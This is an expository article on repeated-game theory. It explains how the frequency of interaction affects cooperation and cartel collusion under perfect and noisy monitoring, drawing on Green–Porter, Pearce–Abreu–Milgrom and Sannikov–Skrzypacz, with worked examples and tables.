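# How the speed of interaction affects cooperation when behaviour is observed with noise

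## Why faster interaction helps when everyone sees everything

People and firms that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without a contract or a court, because each can base its future treatment of the others on how they behave now. Game theorists model such a relationship as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times and care about future payoffs as well as current ones. They use "cooperation" without implying approval, so the term covers two sellers who keep prices high at their customers' expense as well as two partners who both work hard. Economists call the sellers' cooperation collusion, and they developed much of the theory to explain it.

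Cooperation should be easier to sustain when players can revise their actions more often, because someone who cheats profits only until the others react. Competition authorities apply this reasoning to pricing software. In a table of market features that affect collusion, Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017) marked only two that algorithms make more favourable to it, market transparency and frequency of interaction. Japan's Fair Trade Commission took the same view in 2021, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), and Canada's Competition Bureau has since argued that frequent interaction may let algorithms punish deviations more effectively.

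The argument that faster interaction helps cooperation holds when every player sees exactly what the others have done, but it can fail when players have only noisy evidence. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom proved this for partnerships in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991). Sannikov and Skrzypacz went further in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), describing markets in which the ability to react quickly rules out collusion altogether. To understand why a faster response to cheating can protect the cheat, it helps to start with the case without noise, where it does not.

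### A prisoner's dilemma in real time

Two players each choose, in every period, whether to cooperate or defect. Their payoffs are flows, measured per year. If both cooperate, each earns π. A player who defects while the other cooperates earns π + g, where g is the extra flow from defecting. If both defect, each earns 0, and a player who cooperates alone earns less than 0. Played once, this game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

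Time enters through two quantities. The period length Δ is the real time for which a player's action stays fixed, so faster interaction means a smaller Δ. The interest rate r is the rate at which players discount future payoffs per unit of real time. Together they give the discount factor, the weight a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's:

δ = e^(−rΔ)

At an interest rate of 10% a year, the discount factor δ is about 0.905 if a period lasts a year and 0.9997 if it lasts a day. The game has no known last period. If it did, players would have no reason to cooperate in that period, so they would have none in the period before it, and so on back to the start.

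Now suppose both players follow a trigger strategy: cooperate as long as everyone has cooperated so far, and after any defection defect forever. Monitoring is perfect, meaning that every player sees every past action exactly. It is convenient to multiply all present values by r, so that a flow of π lasting forever is worth simply π. A player who sticks to the arrangement then gets π. A player who defects gets π + g for one period and 0 ever after, which is worth (π + g)(1 − e^(−rΔ)). Cooperation is an equilibrium if the second amount does not exceed the first:

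(π + g)(1 − e^(−rΔ)) ≤ π

Rearranging gives e^(−rΔ) ≥ g/(π + g), and taking logarithms gives

rΔ ≤ ln(1 + π/g)

The threat is credible because, once both players expect defection, neither can do better than to defect. It is also the harshest possible threat in this game, since a player can guarantee at least 0 by always defecting. So if the inequality fails, no other strategies can sustain cooperation in every period.

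If π = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.1 a year, the right-hand side is ln 3, about 1.1, so cooperation holds for any period shorter than about eleven years. The comparison is between a defector's gain during the period of cheating, (1 − δ)g, and the loss from the next period onward, δπ.

| Period length Δ | Gain from defecting, (1 − δ)g | Loss from the punishment, δπ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 0.349 | 0.301 |
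| 10 years | 0.316 | 0.368 |
| 1 year | 0.048 | 0.905 |
| 1 month | 0.004 | 0.992 |
| 1 day | 0.0001 | 0.9997 |

Faster interaction can only help here, because shorter periods shrink the gain from cheating toward zero while the loss grows toward the full value of the relationship. However large the temptation, players can cooperate if the period is short enough. With g = 100, where the temptation is a hundred times the cooperative payoff, the period must be about 36 days or less.

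Some online markets come fairly close to these conditions, since sellers post their prices where rivals' software can read them. The OECD describes a British case from 2016 in which two sellers of posters and frames agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace and used pricing software to do it. A seller who cheats in such a market may profit only very briefly before rivals respond.

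The interest rate and the period length enter the condition only through their product, so halving r, which makes the players more patient, has the same effect as halving Δ. Shortening the delay before players learn of each other's actions also has the same effect. If both players can change their actions daily but a bookkeeper reveals the actions only once a year, a defector can collect π + g from one report to the next, and the condition is the one above with the reporting interval in place of Δ. Pearce and colleagues treated a lower interest rate, a shorter period and a shorter reporting lag as three separate changes and found them equivalent under perfect monitoring, but not when monitoring is noisy.

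### The folk theorem

Because patience and speed are interchangeable here, a theorem about patient players also applies to players who interact frequently. The central one is the folk theorem. Informally, if players care enough about the future, repetition can support almost any division of payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold them to.

A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0. Payoffs are "individually rational" when they give every player more than their reservation value. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in any two-player game each feasible, individually rational combination of payoffs can arise in equilibrium once δ is close enough to 1. With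 three or more players, the result also requires a condition on the range of available payoffs, which ensures that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

The proof is difficult because holding someone down to the reservation value may also hurt the punishers, and a threat that nobody would want to carry out deters no one. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided this problem by letting players fall back on the equilibrium of the one-shot game, as the trigger strategy above does. This supports only payoffs better than that equilibrium. To support other payoffs in two-player games, Fudenberg and Maskin had the players hold each other down for a set number of periods after a deviation and then return to cooperating, with further punishment for anyone who doesn't carry out their part.

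Their paper also contains a prisoner's dilemma in which the change is abrupt. The players defect in every period of every equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, but the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation once δ reaches 1/2. The formula above gives the same threshold when g equals π.

Faster interaction only makes cooperation possible. Mutual defection in every period remains an equilibrium at any δ, and many outcomes between that and full cooperation are equilibria too. The folk theorem describes which outcomes players can sustain if they coordinate on them, but it doesn't explain how they would come to do so. On this reading of the authorities' argument about algorithms, faster repricing removes one obstacle to collusion in a transparent market but does not by itself cause collusion.

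The argument for the noiseless case also relies heavily on the fact that the punishment never happens. Everyone can foresee it, so nobody defects, and the players can make the threat as severe as they like without making themselves worse off.

### Price wars that nobody provoked

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) asked how a cartel could police itself when its members cannot see what the others do. They started from George Stigler's argument that the great danger to a cartel is secret price cutting.

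In their model, several firms sell an identical product, and each chooses its output privately. The market price is a function of total output multiplied by a random demand shock that no firm observes. A low price may therefore result from a firm overproducing or from weak demand. This is called imperfect public monitoring because all players see the same signal, but it depends partly on chance as well as on their actions. A public signal is useful to the firms because they always agree on whether the price was low.

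The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its share of a restricted, profitable total output. When the price falls below it, all the firms switch to their Cournot outputs, the quantities they would choose in a one-shot market, which correspond to mutual defection. They keep producing these quantities for a fixed time regardless of the price and then restrict output again, so an outsider would see a price war followed by a recovery.

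What this costs is easy to work out in the notation above. Measure profits from the Cournot level, so that a war yields 0 and normal times yield π. Let F be the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period when every firm is complying, and let a war last T − 1 periods. Average profit under the scheme is then

v = π(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F)

Without noise, F would be 0 and the firms would keep all of π. Green and Porter illustrate their model with an industry whose trade association publishes prices weekly, where F is 0.025 and a war lasts ten weeks. Normal conduct lasts forty weeks on average between wars, so a war breaks out about once a year and the firms spend a fifth of their time in one. At an interest rate of 10% a year, v is about 0.8π, and the firms lose the rest by punishing offences that nobody committed. If they answered a low price with permanent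 war, as in the trigger strategy of the noiseless game, they would keep only about 7% of π. Any sensible scheme here therefore includes forgiveness after a while, which had no purpose under perfect monitoring.

The wars do have to hurt, though. If a firm that overproduces raises the probability of a war from F to F′, and gains a flow g while it does so, the scheme deters it when

(1 − δ)g ≤ (F′ − F)(δ − δ^T)v

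Deterrence comes from the difference between the two probabilities, and the cost comes from F, the probability of war when everyone behaves. A signal is useful to a cartel if cheating makes a war much more likely and bad luck seldom starts one when firms are honest. Green and Porter let firms adjust output by small amounts, so in their version the profit from producing slightly more must exactly balance the added risk of setting off a war. Citing related work by Porter, they add that under the best scheme of this type, firms produce somewhat more than a monopolist would, even in normal times. They give up some of the monopoly profit so that wars can be rarer and shorter.

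As a result, no firm ever cheats, and all of them know it. When the price collapses, each firm correctly concludes that demand was weak, because the others had no reason to overproduce. They fight the price war anyway, partly because Cournot output is each firm's best reply once the others have switched to it. They also understand that if they excused low prices on the grounds that no one had cheated, overproducing would become profitable and firms would start doing it.

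In Green and Porter's model, sudden collapses in price hold the cartel together. Economists had tended to read such a collapse, when cost and demand had not visibly changed, as a sign that a cartel was breaking down, and some concluded that regulators need not bother with the industry. Green and Porter's example is American rail freight in the 1880s, for which Porter had estimated values close to those in the illustration. They call this presumptive evidence and concede that few industries satisfy their assumptions. Sannikov and Skrzypacz also point out that the railway cartel collected figures on its individual members' market shares, whereas the model does not allow for accurate, up-to-date share information. The episode therefore fits the theory in outline but does not show that price was the only information the railways had.

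A punishment triggered when nobody defected is a false positive, or type I error. How much harm it does depends on the form of the punishment. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, distinguish two main ways to provide incentives in a repeated game. The first is value burning, which lowers everyone's future payoff. A price war is the standard example, and one started by mistake is a loss to the group. The second is a transfer, which moves future payoff or money from one player to another without lowering the total, so a mistaken transfer harms the player punished but not the group as a whole.

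The makers of lysine, an amino acid, ran a cartel that came to rely on something like a transfer. They had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and a company that had sold more than its allotment was to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. This arrangement requires evidence about individual firms. Green and Porter's market provides none, because the price depends only on total output, so a low price doesn't implicate any particular firm. Even if one firm were suspected, its rivals couldn't punish it separately, because with one product and one price they can't hurt it without hurting themselves and each other.

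## Separate events as evidence: why bad news can support cooperation and good news cannot

Pearce and colleagues worked out how much cooperation players can sustain in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma when they can only punish collectively. The players are partners in a joint venture. Each privately chooses to work (cooperate) or shirk (defect), and both then see the same noisy evidence. The analysis covers symmetric equilibria, in which both partners do the same thing after any history of evidence. Their future payoffs therefore rise and fall together, so only value burning can give them an incentive to work.

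### What false positives cost

Suppose the partners cooperate until some incriminating evidence appears. As before, F is the probability that it appears in a period when both cooperate, and F′ the probability when one defects. Once it appears, they switch to permanent mutual defection with probability α, using a random draw that both can see, and otherwise carry on as before. The value of the relationship, v, then consists of this period's payoff plus, if no punishment begins, the same value again from the next period:

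v = (1 − δ)π + δ(1 − αF)v

Green and Porter's condition for deterrence, with a price war that never ends and begins only with probability α, becomes

(1 − δ)g ≤ δα(F′ − F)v

Since false positives are costly, the partners should lower α until the two sides are equal. The equality gives δαv = (1 − δ)g/(F′ − F), and substituting this into the first equation gives

v = π − gF/(F′ − F) = π − g/(l − 1)

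Here l = F′/F is the likelihood ratio, so the evidence that triggers punishment is l times as likely after a defection as under full cooperation.

The term g/(l − 1) is the loss from false positives. To deter defection, a defector's expected punishment must exceed a cooperator's by g. Because the defector's expected punishment is l times the cooperator's, the cooperator's must be g/(l − 1). With π = 1 and g = 0.5, the partners lose 0.05 if the evidence is eleven times as likely after a defection, and 0.25 if it is three times as likely. At a ratio of 1.5, the loss equals the whole benefit of cooperating, and only mutual defection remains.

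The discount factor does not appear in the formula. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, slides for a course at MIT, derives the same expression for a signal with only two values and explains why patience does not raise the payoff. More patient partners can punish with a lower probability, but each punishment harms them more, and the two effects cancel. Wolitzky also notes that a temporary punishment like Green and Porter's would work as well as the random draw.

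Patience still matters because the probability α cannot exceed 1, so the partners need (1 − δ)g ≤ δ(F′ − F)v. This limits how selective they can be about evidence. A very incriminating observation has a high likelihood ratio, but if it seldom appears even after a defection, the threat of punishing it will not deter defection. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, proved that the best scheme imposes the worst available punishment when an observation is more incriminating than a cut-off. More patient players can set the cut-off higher. Their model has one long-lived player facing a succession of opponents who each play once, but the same formula for v applies because there too the only way to create incentives is to lower the payoff after bad evidence.

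### Evidence that comes as events

The result now depends on how l changes as the period gets shorter, which in turn depends on how evidence accumulates over time. Pearce and colleagues used a Poisson signal, a series of separate events that occur at random moments. The events arrive at an average rate of λ a year if both partners cooperate and μ a year if one defects. They are bad news if μ is larger than λ and good news if it is smaller.

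Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe a business of each kind. In the first, the partners run a plant under a long-term contract with steady revenue. Production mistakes occasionally lead to expensive repairs or customer complaints, and these losses are more frequent when a partner shirks. In the second, the partners prepare proposals for a few large clients. Their expertise differs, so neither can judge the other's contribution. They learn about effort only when a client accepts a proposal, which happens less often if a partner shirks.

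With an arrival rate of λ, the probability of exactly n events in a period of length Δ is

e^(−λΔ)(λΔ)ⁿ/n!

If events arrive at rate λ, the probability of one event in a short period of length Δ is roughly λΔ, and the probability of two or more is roughly (λΔ)²/2. Halving the period halves the first probability and the gain from defecting for one period, which is about rΔg, but it cuts the second probability by three quarters. A rule that punishes two or more events therefore loses its deterrent effect faster than the temptation to defect shrinks.

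For example, suppose that a period lasts a day, the interest rate is 10% a year, g is 0.5, and losses arrive once a year under cooperation and three times a year after a defection. The gain from shirking for a day is about 0.00014. The probability of two or more losses on that day is about 0.00003, so even if they were certain to end a relationship worth 1, this would lower the shirker's expected payoff by only 0.00003. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show more generally that the gain from a deviation is proportional to Δ and punishments cannot exceed the range of future payoffs, so events with a probability proportional to Δ² contribute almost nothing to incentives. When Δ is small, the players can in practice respond only to whether an event happened.

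### Bad news

If the events are bad news, the partners punish when one occurs. The probability that at least one occurs in a period is 1 − e^(−λΔ) under cooperation and 1 − e^(−μΔ) after a defection. Both go to zero with Δ, but their ratio goes to μ/λ. A single loss is μ/λ times as likely when someone is shirking, however short the period in which it falls. As Δ shrinks to zero, the best symmetric payoff therefore tends to

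v = π − gλ/(μ − λ)

The punishment must also be large enough to deter. Over a short period the gain from defecting is about rΔg, and the added risk of losing v is at most (μ − λ)Δ. The Δ cancels, leaving rg ≤ (μ − λ)v. Substituting for v, cooperation survives at high frequency if

r ≤ (μ − λ)π/g − λ

With π = 1, g = 0.5, λ = 1 and μ = 3, the payoff in the limit is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, and cooperation is possible at any interest rate up to 300% a year. At r = 0.1, the partners respond to each loss by ending cooperation for good with probability 1/30. They could instead respond to every loss with about four months of mutual defection. Losses come about once a year while they cooperate, so they would spend roughly a quarter of their time defecting, always in response to accidental losses.

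In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's plant example, each partner earns 2 if both work, and a partner who shirks alone earns 4. Losses arrive at a rate of 0.25 when both work and 3.25 when one shirks. Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that each partner must give up 2/3 of a unit of future payoff whenever a loss arrives. At a rate of 0.25, this lowers each partner's payoff by 1/6, to about 1.83, and the formula gives the same value.

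Bernard (2023), in *Continuous-Time Games with Imperfect and Abrupt Information*, studied games without periods, in which players can change their actions at any moment. When incentives rest on events alone, the best equilibria have the same form. Players hold their actions constant until the next event because they learn nothing before then that calls for a change. Bernard also found that cooperation can collapse when players are too impatient, because they need heavier punishments and the value of the relationship limits how heavy a punishment can be. The upper limit on r above is a simple case of this.

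### What the players lose by acting faster

Slower partners in the same business earn more than the payoff of 0.75 at high frequency. The table gives the best symmetric payoff for the bad-news example and for a good-news example, both at an interest rate of 10%. The good-news example swaps the two arrival rates, so events arrive three times a year under cooperation and once a year after a defection.

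| Period length Δ | Bad news (λ = 1, μ = 3) | Good news (λ = 3, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.997 | 0.922 |
| 6 months | 0.992 | 0.709 |
| 3 months | 0.980 | 0.229 |
| 5 weeks | 0.958 | 0 |
| 4 days | 0.875 | 0 |
| 9 hours | 0.761 | 0 |
| Limit as Δ → 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Partners who fix their actions for a year can count the whole year's losses before deciding whether to punish. They always punish after seven or more losses, and about two times in five after exactly six. The probability of six or more losses in a year is about 0.0006 if both partners work and 0.08 if one shirks. Punishment is nearly 190 times as likely when one partner shirks, so false positives do almost no harm. Partners who choose new actions every nine hours hardly ever see two losses in one period, so they must punish single losses, which are only three times as likely when someone shirks.

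A period can be too long for cooperation. With twelve-year periods, the partners in the previous section could not cooperate even with perfect monitoring. But Pearce and colleagues proved that when players are patient enough, meaning that the interest rate is small, shortening the period always reduces the possibilities for cooperation, whereas reducing the interest rate always increases them.

The two changes can lead to opposite extremes. Suppose shirking raises the rate of losses from 1 a year to only 1.2. As Δ shrinks, the likelihood ratio tends to 1.2, and the cost of false positives, g/(l − 1), tends to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which exceeds the value of cooperation, 1. For short enough periods, the partners therefore defect in every period of every symmetric equilibrium. This holds at any interest rate, however low, because the cost does not depend on r.

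The payoff rises if the period stays at one year and the interest rate falls instead. A year with n losses is 1.2ⁿe^(−0.2) times as likely when one partner shirks, and this ratio grows without limit as n increases. At r = 1% the partners can punish years with about four or more losses, which gives a payoff of 0.36. At 0.1% they can overlook nearly all years with fewer than six, and the payoff rises to 0.68. As r goes to zero, they keep raising the cut-off, the payoff lost to false positives disappears, and the total payoff slowly approaches the full 1. At an interest rate of 0.0001% a year, it is still only 0.87.

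So cooperation becomes fully efficient as r goes to zero at a fixed Δ, but disappears as Δ goes to zero at a fixed r. In this example, at r = 1%, partners can cooperate if they act once a year but not if they act every eleven months. At the table's 10% interest rate, evidence this weak cannot support cooperation at any period length.

Greater patience and more frequent interaction both push the discount factor δ toward 1, and under perfect monitoring nothing else matters. With noisy monitoring, the folk theorem lets δ approach 1 while the quality of each period's signal stays the same. This is a reasonable description of players who become more patient, but not of players who act more often, because a short period means little discounting between updates but also little information (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 8*). An early version of the paper by Pearce and colleagues, from 1988, had already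 concluded that shortening the period could destroy all incentives to cooperate, contrary to the usual reading of the folk theorem.

### Good news

When the events are good news, the incriminating evidence is that nothing happened. The probability of no event in a period is e^(−λΔ) if both partners work and e^(−μΔ) if one shirks, so the likelihood ratio is

l = e^((λ − μ)Δ)

and the best symmetric payoff, provided it is positive and the partners are patient enough, is

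v = π − g/(e^((λ − μ)Δ) − 1)

With λ = 3, μ = 1 and the same payoffs as before, a year without a client is e², or about 7.4, times as likely when one partner has shirked. False positives reduce the partners' payoff by 0.08, to 0.92. Greater patience does not raise it, even as r goes to zero, because a year with no clients is the strongest evidence of shirking they can get. In the bad-news case, patient partners could always wait for a worse year before punishing.

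As the period gets shorter, the likelihood ratio falls toward 1, because a brief spell without a client is likely even when both partners work. At three months the ratio is 1.65 and most of the benefit is gone. Cooperation requires a ratio above 1.5, so it fails for every Δ below ln(1.5)/2, about 0.20 years or ten and a half weeks, however patient the partners are. The same result holds for other rates because, with good news, e^((λ − μ)Δ) tends to 1 as Δ shrinks. Below some period length, symmetric cooperation is therefore impossible, however much more often clients accept when both partners work.

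The two businesses have the same two rates, exchanged, but very different results. In the bad-news business, the probability of a loss on a given day is 0.0027 if both partners work and 0.0082 if one shirks. In the good-news business, the probability of a day without a client is 0.9918 if both work and 0.9973 if one shirks. Shirking raises the probability of the incriminating observation, a loss or a day without a client, by 0.0055 in both cases, so punishing partners after that observation deters shirking equally well. But honest partners in the first business see a loss about once a year, while honest partners in the second go without a client on all but about three days of the year, so they must risk punishment some 360 times as often to get the same deterrence.

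They might try to compensate by punishing each empty day with a very small probability. If the relationship were worth the full 1, a probability of 2.5% would be enough to offset the 0.00014 gained from a day of shirking. But nearly every day is empty, so cooperation would then last only about forty days on average, and at a 10% interest rate such a relationship is worth about 0.01. Losing 0.01 is too little to deter shirking, even if the partners end cooperation after every empty day. Raising the probability makes the relationship worth still less. As Fudenberg and Levine explain it, punishment must be frequent when the signal is good news, and many independent chances of a serious punishment within a short time leave the players so little to lose that they do no better than if they always defected.

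If partners choose their effort daily, punishing only a year with no clients will not keep them working all year, even though such a year is still strong evidence of shirking. They see the clients arrive, so once the first has accepted, perhaps in April, both partners know they will not be punished for that year and can shirk until January. Partners who fix their effort for the whole year never have this opportunity. Withholding the news until the end of the year would also remove it, a remedy that Pearce and colleagues analysed in the same paper.

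More elaborate rules for using the record don't solve the problem either. Under any rule, each partner's expected future payoff after a given day must lie between 0, the value of permanent defection, and v, the value of the best symmetric equilibrium. The rule sets future payoffs within that range based on what happened that day, and those payoffs must make working that day worthwhile. The formula for v already uses the best such payoffs.

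### What the result assumes

Good news fails to support cooperation when the partners are treated symmetrically, but it can help when they are not. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show this with their example of partners who prepare proposals. Clients accept at a rate of 8 when both work, 5 when one works and 1 when neither does. A partner who works alone earns −1 and the idle one earns 4, so their total payoff is 3, compared with 4 when both work and 0 when neither does. As the period shrinks, the best symmetric payoff falls to zero. The partners can do better if one works while the other rests, and each acceptance shifts some future payoff from the idle partner to the working one. Acceptances then give information about one identifiable partner, who can be rewarded without lowering the total.

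The same arrangement cannot make both partners work at once. A transfer from the first to the second whenever business is poor would give the first a reason to work but the second a reason to shirk, because the second would profit from poor business. Wolitzky uses this argument to show that a single two-valued signal, equally informative about both players, cannot support payoffs close to full cooperation even in asymmetric equilibria. So the asymmetric arrangement recovers part of what is lost under good news at high frequency, but not the outcome in which both partners contribute.

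The model also gives each player only two actions, so there is only one deviation to deter and one likelihood ratio to calculate. If partners could also shirk a little, each degree of shirking would have its own gain and its own effect on the arrival rate, and the punishment would have to deter all of them. Events that are strong evidence that a partner is doing nothing may be much weaker evidence that a partner is leaving an hour early.

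A model with only one type of event leaves out many real partnerships, which produce both good and bad news along with ordinary fluctuations in revenue. Bernard's example is a joint venture whose revenue varies from day to day and occasionally drops when one of the firms gets bad press. Partners who see both clients and complaints can base punishment on the complaints and need not treat a day without a client as suspicious. For two-player games with any mixture of events and continuous fluctuations, Bernard characterises the full set of equilibrium payoffs, including asymmetric ones, and notes that this result was new even for games with events alone.

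The comparison between fast and slow players depends most on the assumption that λ and μ do not vary with Δ. The partners act more often, but clients and accidents do not arrive more often. The calculation changes if faster action also produces more evidence per unit of time. If a firm that reprices twice as often also makes twice as many informative sales, each period may contain as much evidence as before, and a shorter period then has the same effect as greater patience.

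Even with a fixed flow of events, the players may not see each event separately. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals*, treat each signal as the total of many small events, such as sales or completed tasks, and show that the outcome at high frequency depends on how many events each signal combines. The analysis above suits a partnership with three clients a year, where a day brings one acceptance or none. In a shop with thousands of customers, even an hour's takings combine many purchases, so the owners see something closer to a Brownian signal, which drifts and fluctuates without sudden jumps. No single movement in it is as informative as an accident or a lost contract.

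## Continuous noise: why firms that react quickly cannot collude

A cartel that sells a bulk commodity usually watches a market price, which is more like the shop's takings than the plant's accidents. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) proved that, as the period length shrinks to zero and firms can change their output more quickly, the most a cartel can earn with this kind of evidence falls to what its members would earn with no agreement.

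### The market and the theorem

Two firms sell an identical product. In each period, each firm privately chooses a supply rate, meaning the quantity it sells per unit of time, and keeps to it for a time Δ. Neither firm sees the other's choice. Both see the average market price over the period,

p = P(Q) + ε

where Q is total supply, P(Q) is the expected price, which falls as Q rises, and ε is a normally distributed shock with mean zero and variance σ²/Δ. Production costs nothing in the basic version, so a firm's profit is its revenue.

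The variance is larger in short periods because random movements have less time to cancel out. Suppose the market quotes a price every second, with independent noise of the same variance in each quote. The average over an hour is then much more precise than the average over a minute. Cutting the period to a quarter of its length doubles the standard deviation of the average price. The amount of information per unit of time does not depend on Δ, as in the partnership with accidents and clients.

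Without an agreement, each firm produces its Cournot quantity. The firms would earn more by together producing less, and the most by splitting a monopolist's output. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that, as Δ goes to zero with r and σ fixed, the highest total profit in any equilibrium converges to the Cournot total. This holds even if the arrangement treats the firms differently, and even if the firms can pay each other.

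This result depends on three conditions. Information about the market must arrive continuously, without sudden revealing events. The firms must be able to respond to it quickly. The public evidence must reflect only total supply, so that one firm's overproduction looks exactly like the other's.

### How false positives multiply

Suppose the firms agree to produce less than the Cournot quantities. A firm that cheats gains a flow of profit g and lowers the expected price by d. Over one period its gain is worth about rΔg. The most a punishment can cost the firm is its entire future profit, V, so cheating must raise the probability of punishment by at least

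F′ − F ≈ rΔg/V

As Δ shrinks, this required increase shrinks in proportion.

The best rule for deterring a given deviation is a tail test, which triggers punishment when the price falls below a cut-off. Let the cut-off be z standard deviations below the price the firms expect when both comply. The probability of a false positive is then F = Φ(−z), the area under the bell curve to the left of −z. One standard deviation of the average price is σ/√Δ, so cheating moves the expected price down by only d√Δ/σ standard deviations. For a small shift, the rise in the probability of punishment is roughly the size of the shift times the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, φ(z):

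F′ − F ≈ φ(z) · d√Δ/σ

The left-hand side has to be proportional to Δ, and the right-hand side already contains √Δ. The height of the curve must supply the other √Δ, so

φ(z) = k√Δ, with k = rgσ/(Vd)

Far out in the tail, the area Φ(−z) is approximately φ(z)/z, so the probability of a false positive is about k√Δ/z. Since z grows very slowly as Δ shrinks, this probability is nearly proportional to √Δ. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's formal version is that, once Δ is small enough, F exceeds any given multiple of Δ raised to any given power greater than one half.

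There are 1/Δ periods in a unit of time, so the number of false punishments per unit of time is about k/(z√Δ), which grows without limit as Δ shrinks. In the table, k and d/σ equal 1 and z solves φ(z) = √Δ. In each row, cheating adds about one expected punishment per unit of time, which is the amount needed to deter it.

| Period length Δ | Cut-off z | False positives per period, F | False positives per unit of time | Likelihood ratio l |
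|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.66 | 0.048 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.0001 | 2.72 | 0.0033 | 33 | 1.03 |
| 0.000001 | 3.46 | 0.00027 | 270 | 1.004 |

As periods get shorter, the cut-off becomes stricter and false positives become rarer in each period, but the number of periods per unit of time grows faster than the false-positive rate falls. At Δ = 0.0001, honest firms would set off a punishment about 33 times per unit of time, and a firm that cheated throughout would set off about 34. For partners who punish accidents, false positives per unit of time instead approach a constant.

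The loss from false positives was gF/(F′ − F) in the partnership, and the same expression applies here. Substituting the two probabilities gives

loss ≈ gσ/(dz√Δ)

If the firms colluded only slightly, this loss would be smaller because each firm would have less to gain from cheating, but the agreement would also bring in less profit. Near the Cournot quantities, the gain from producing one more unit and the benefit of the agreement both shrink in proportion to how far the firms have cut output. False positives therefore take away about the same share of the benefit from a mild agreement as from an ambitious one, and when periods are short enough, the loss is larger than the benefit.

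A very low price would be much better evidence of cheating. The likelihood ratio of a normally distributed price rises without limit in the tail, and Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that an employer who can impose unlimited penalties can exploit this. As Fudenberg and Levine explain, the employer can reserve punishment for the most extreme results and make it so severe that workers hardly ever risk shirking. A cartel cannot do this because its members can lose no more than their future profits. At Δ = 0.0001 in the table, a price would have to be about 69 standard deviations below its expected value to be twice as likely with cheating as without it. Such a price practically never occurs, so the threat of punishing it does not deter cheating.

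More patient firms can move the cut-off further into the tail. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that at any fixed Δ, the best equilibrium approaches full collusion as r goes to zero. In the good-news partnership, by contrast, even unlimited patience could not sustain cooperation once the period was too short. But for firms with any given level of patience, a short enough period still destroys collusion.

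### Why firms cannot wait for more evidence

If a day's price is too noisy, the firms might judge conduct on the average price over two days. A low two-day average is better evidence of a deviation than a low price on either day alone, so the firms could use it to deter the same deviation with fewer false positives. This is why firms that can change output only every second day do better than firms that can change it daily, as long as Δ is small.

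Firms that can change output daily cannot copy slower firms. Suppose they agree to keep output constant for two days and to start a price war if the two daily price shocks, measured in standard deviations, add up to less than −4. Before the first day, the probability of a war is about 0.2%. If the first shock is +1, a war requires a second shock below −5, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. A firm that sees the first price can then overproduce on the second day with almost no risk of starting a war. If the first shock is −2, the probability of a war is 2.3%, and a firm has good reason to cut its output below the agreed level to avoid one.

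Each firm can foresee this on the first day. If it overproduces and the price comes out low, it can still reduce the risk of a price war by cutting back on the second day, so overproducing costs less than it would if output were fixed. The rival lowers that cost further, because it also sees the low price and cuts back. The firm that overproduced keeps all of the first day's gain, while both firms share the cost of averting the war.

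Sannikov and Skrzypacz attribute the collapse mainly to this sharing of the cost. A decision-maker with no rival would benefit from being able to adjust halfway through. When rivals can adjust, each relies on the other to repair the damage, so both overproduce from the start. The argument applies whether the review comes every ten days or every month, as long as the firms see the prices and can react before the review.

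### How much profit survives in an example

Sannikov and Skrzypacz computed an example in which the expected price is P = 1 − Q, the interest rate is 10% a year and σ is 0.03. In the Cournot equilibrium, each firm supplies 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. Under full collusion, each supplies 1/4 and earns 0.125, which is 12.5% more. The average price over a day has a standard deviation of about 0.57, which is larger than the expected price of 0.5 under full collusion.

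They calculated bounds on the profit in the best equilibrium, because its exact value depends on details such as the firms' production capacity. For the lower bound, they assumed that the firms punish a low price by returning to the Cournot quantities for good. For the upper bound, they assumed that a punished firm earns nothing from then on, which is the harshest possible punishment because a firm can always guarantee itself zero by shutting down. With 100 moves a year, the upper bound is about 0.113, so the firms earn at most about 1.5% more than the Cournot profit.

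The same calculation at other period lengths gives the following bounds on the extra profit.

| Period length Δ | Lower bound (return to Cournot) | Upper bound (zero profit for good) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 1 year | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 month | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 1 week | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 3.65 days (100 moves a year) | 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 day | 0 | less than 0.01% |

Firms keep most of the benefit of a cartel if they set output once a year, but practically none if they set it daily. The best period length in this market is longer than a year, since even the lower bound on profit at five years exceeds the upper bound at one. But very long periods also undermine collusion, as they do under perfect monitoring, because a firm that cheats on the full-collusion agreement can raise its profit from 0.125 to about 0.141 until the next decision. If the punishment is a return to Cournot,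 cheating is profitable once a period lasts more than about 6.4 years, even without noise. Profit is therefore highest at an intermediate speed.

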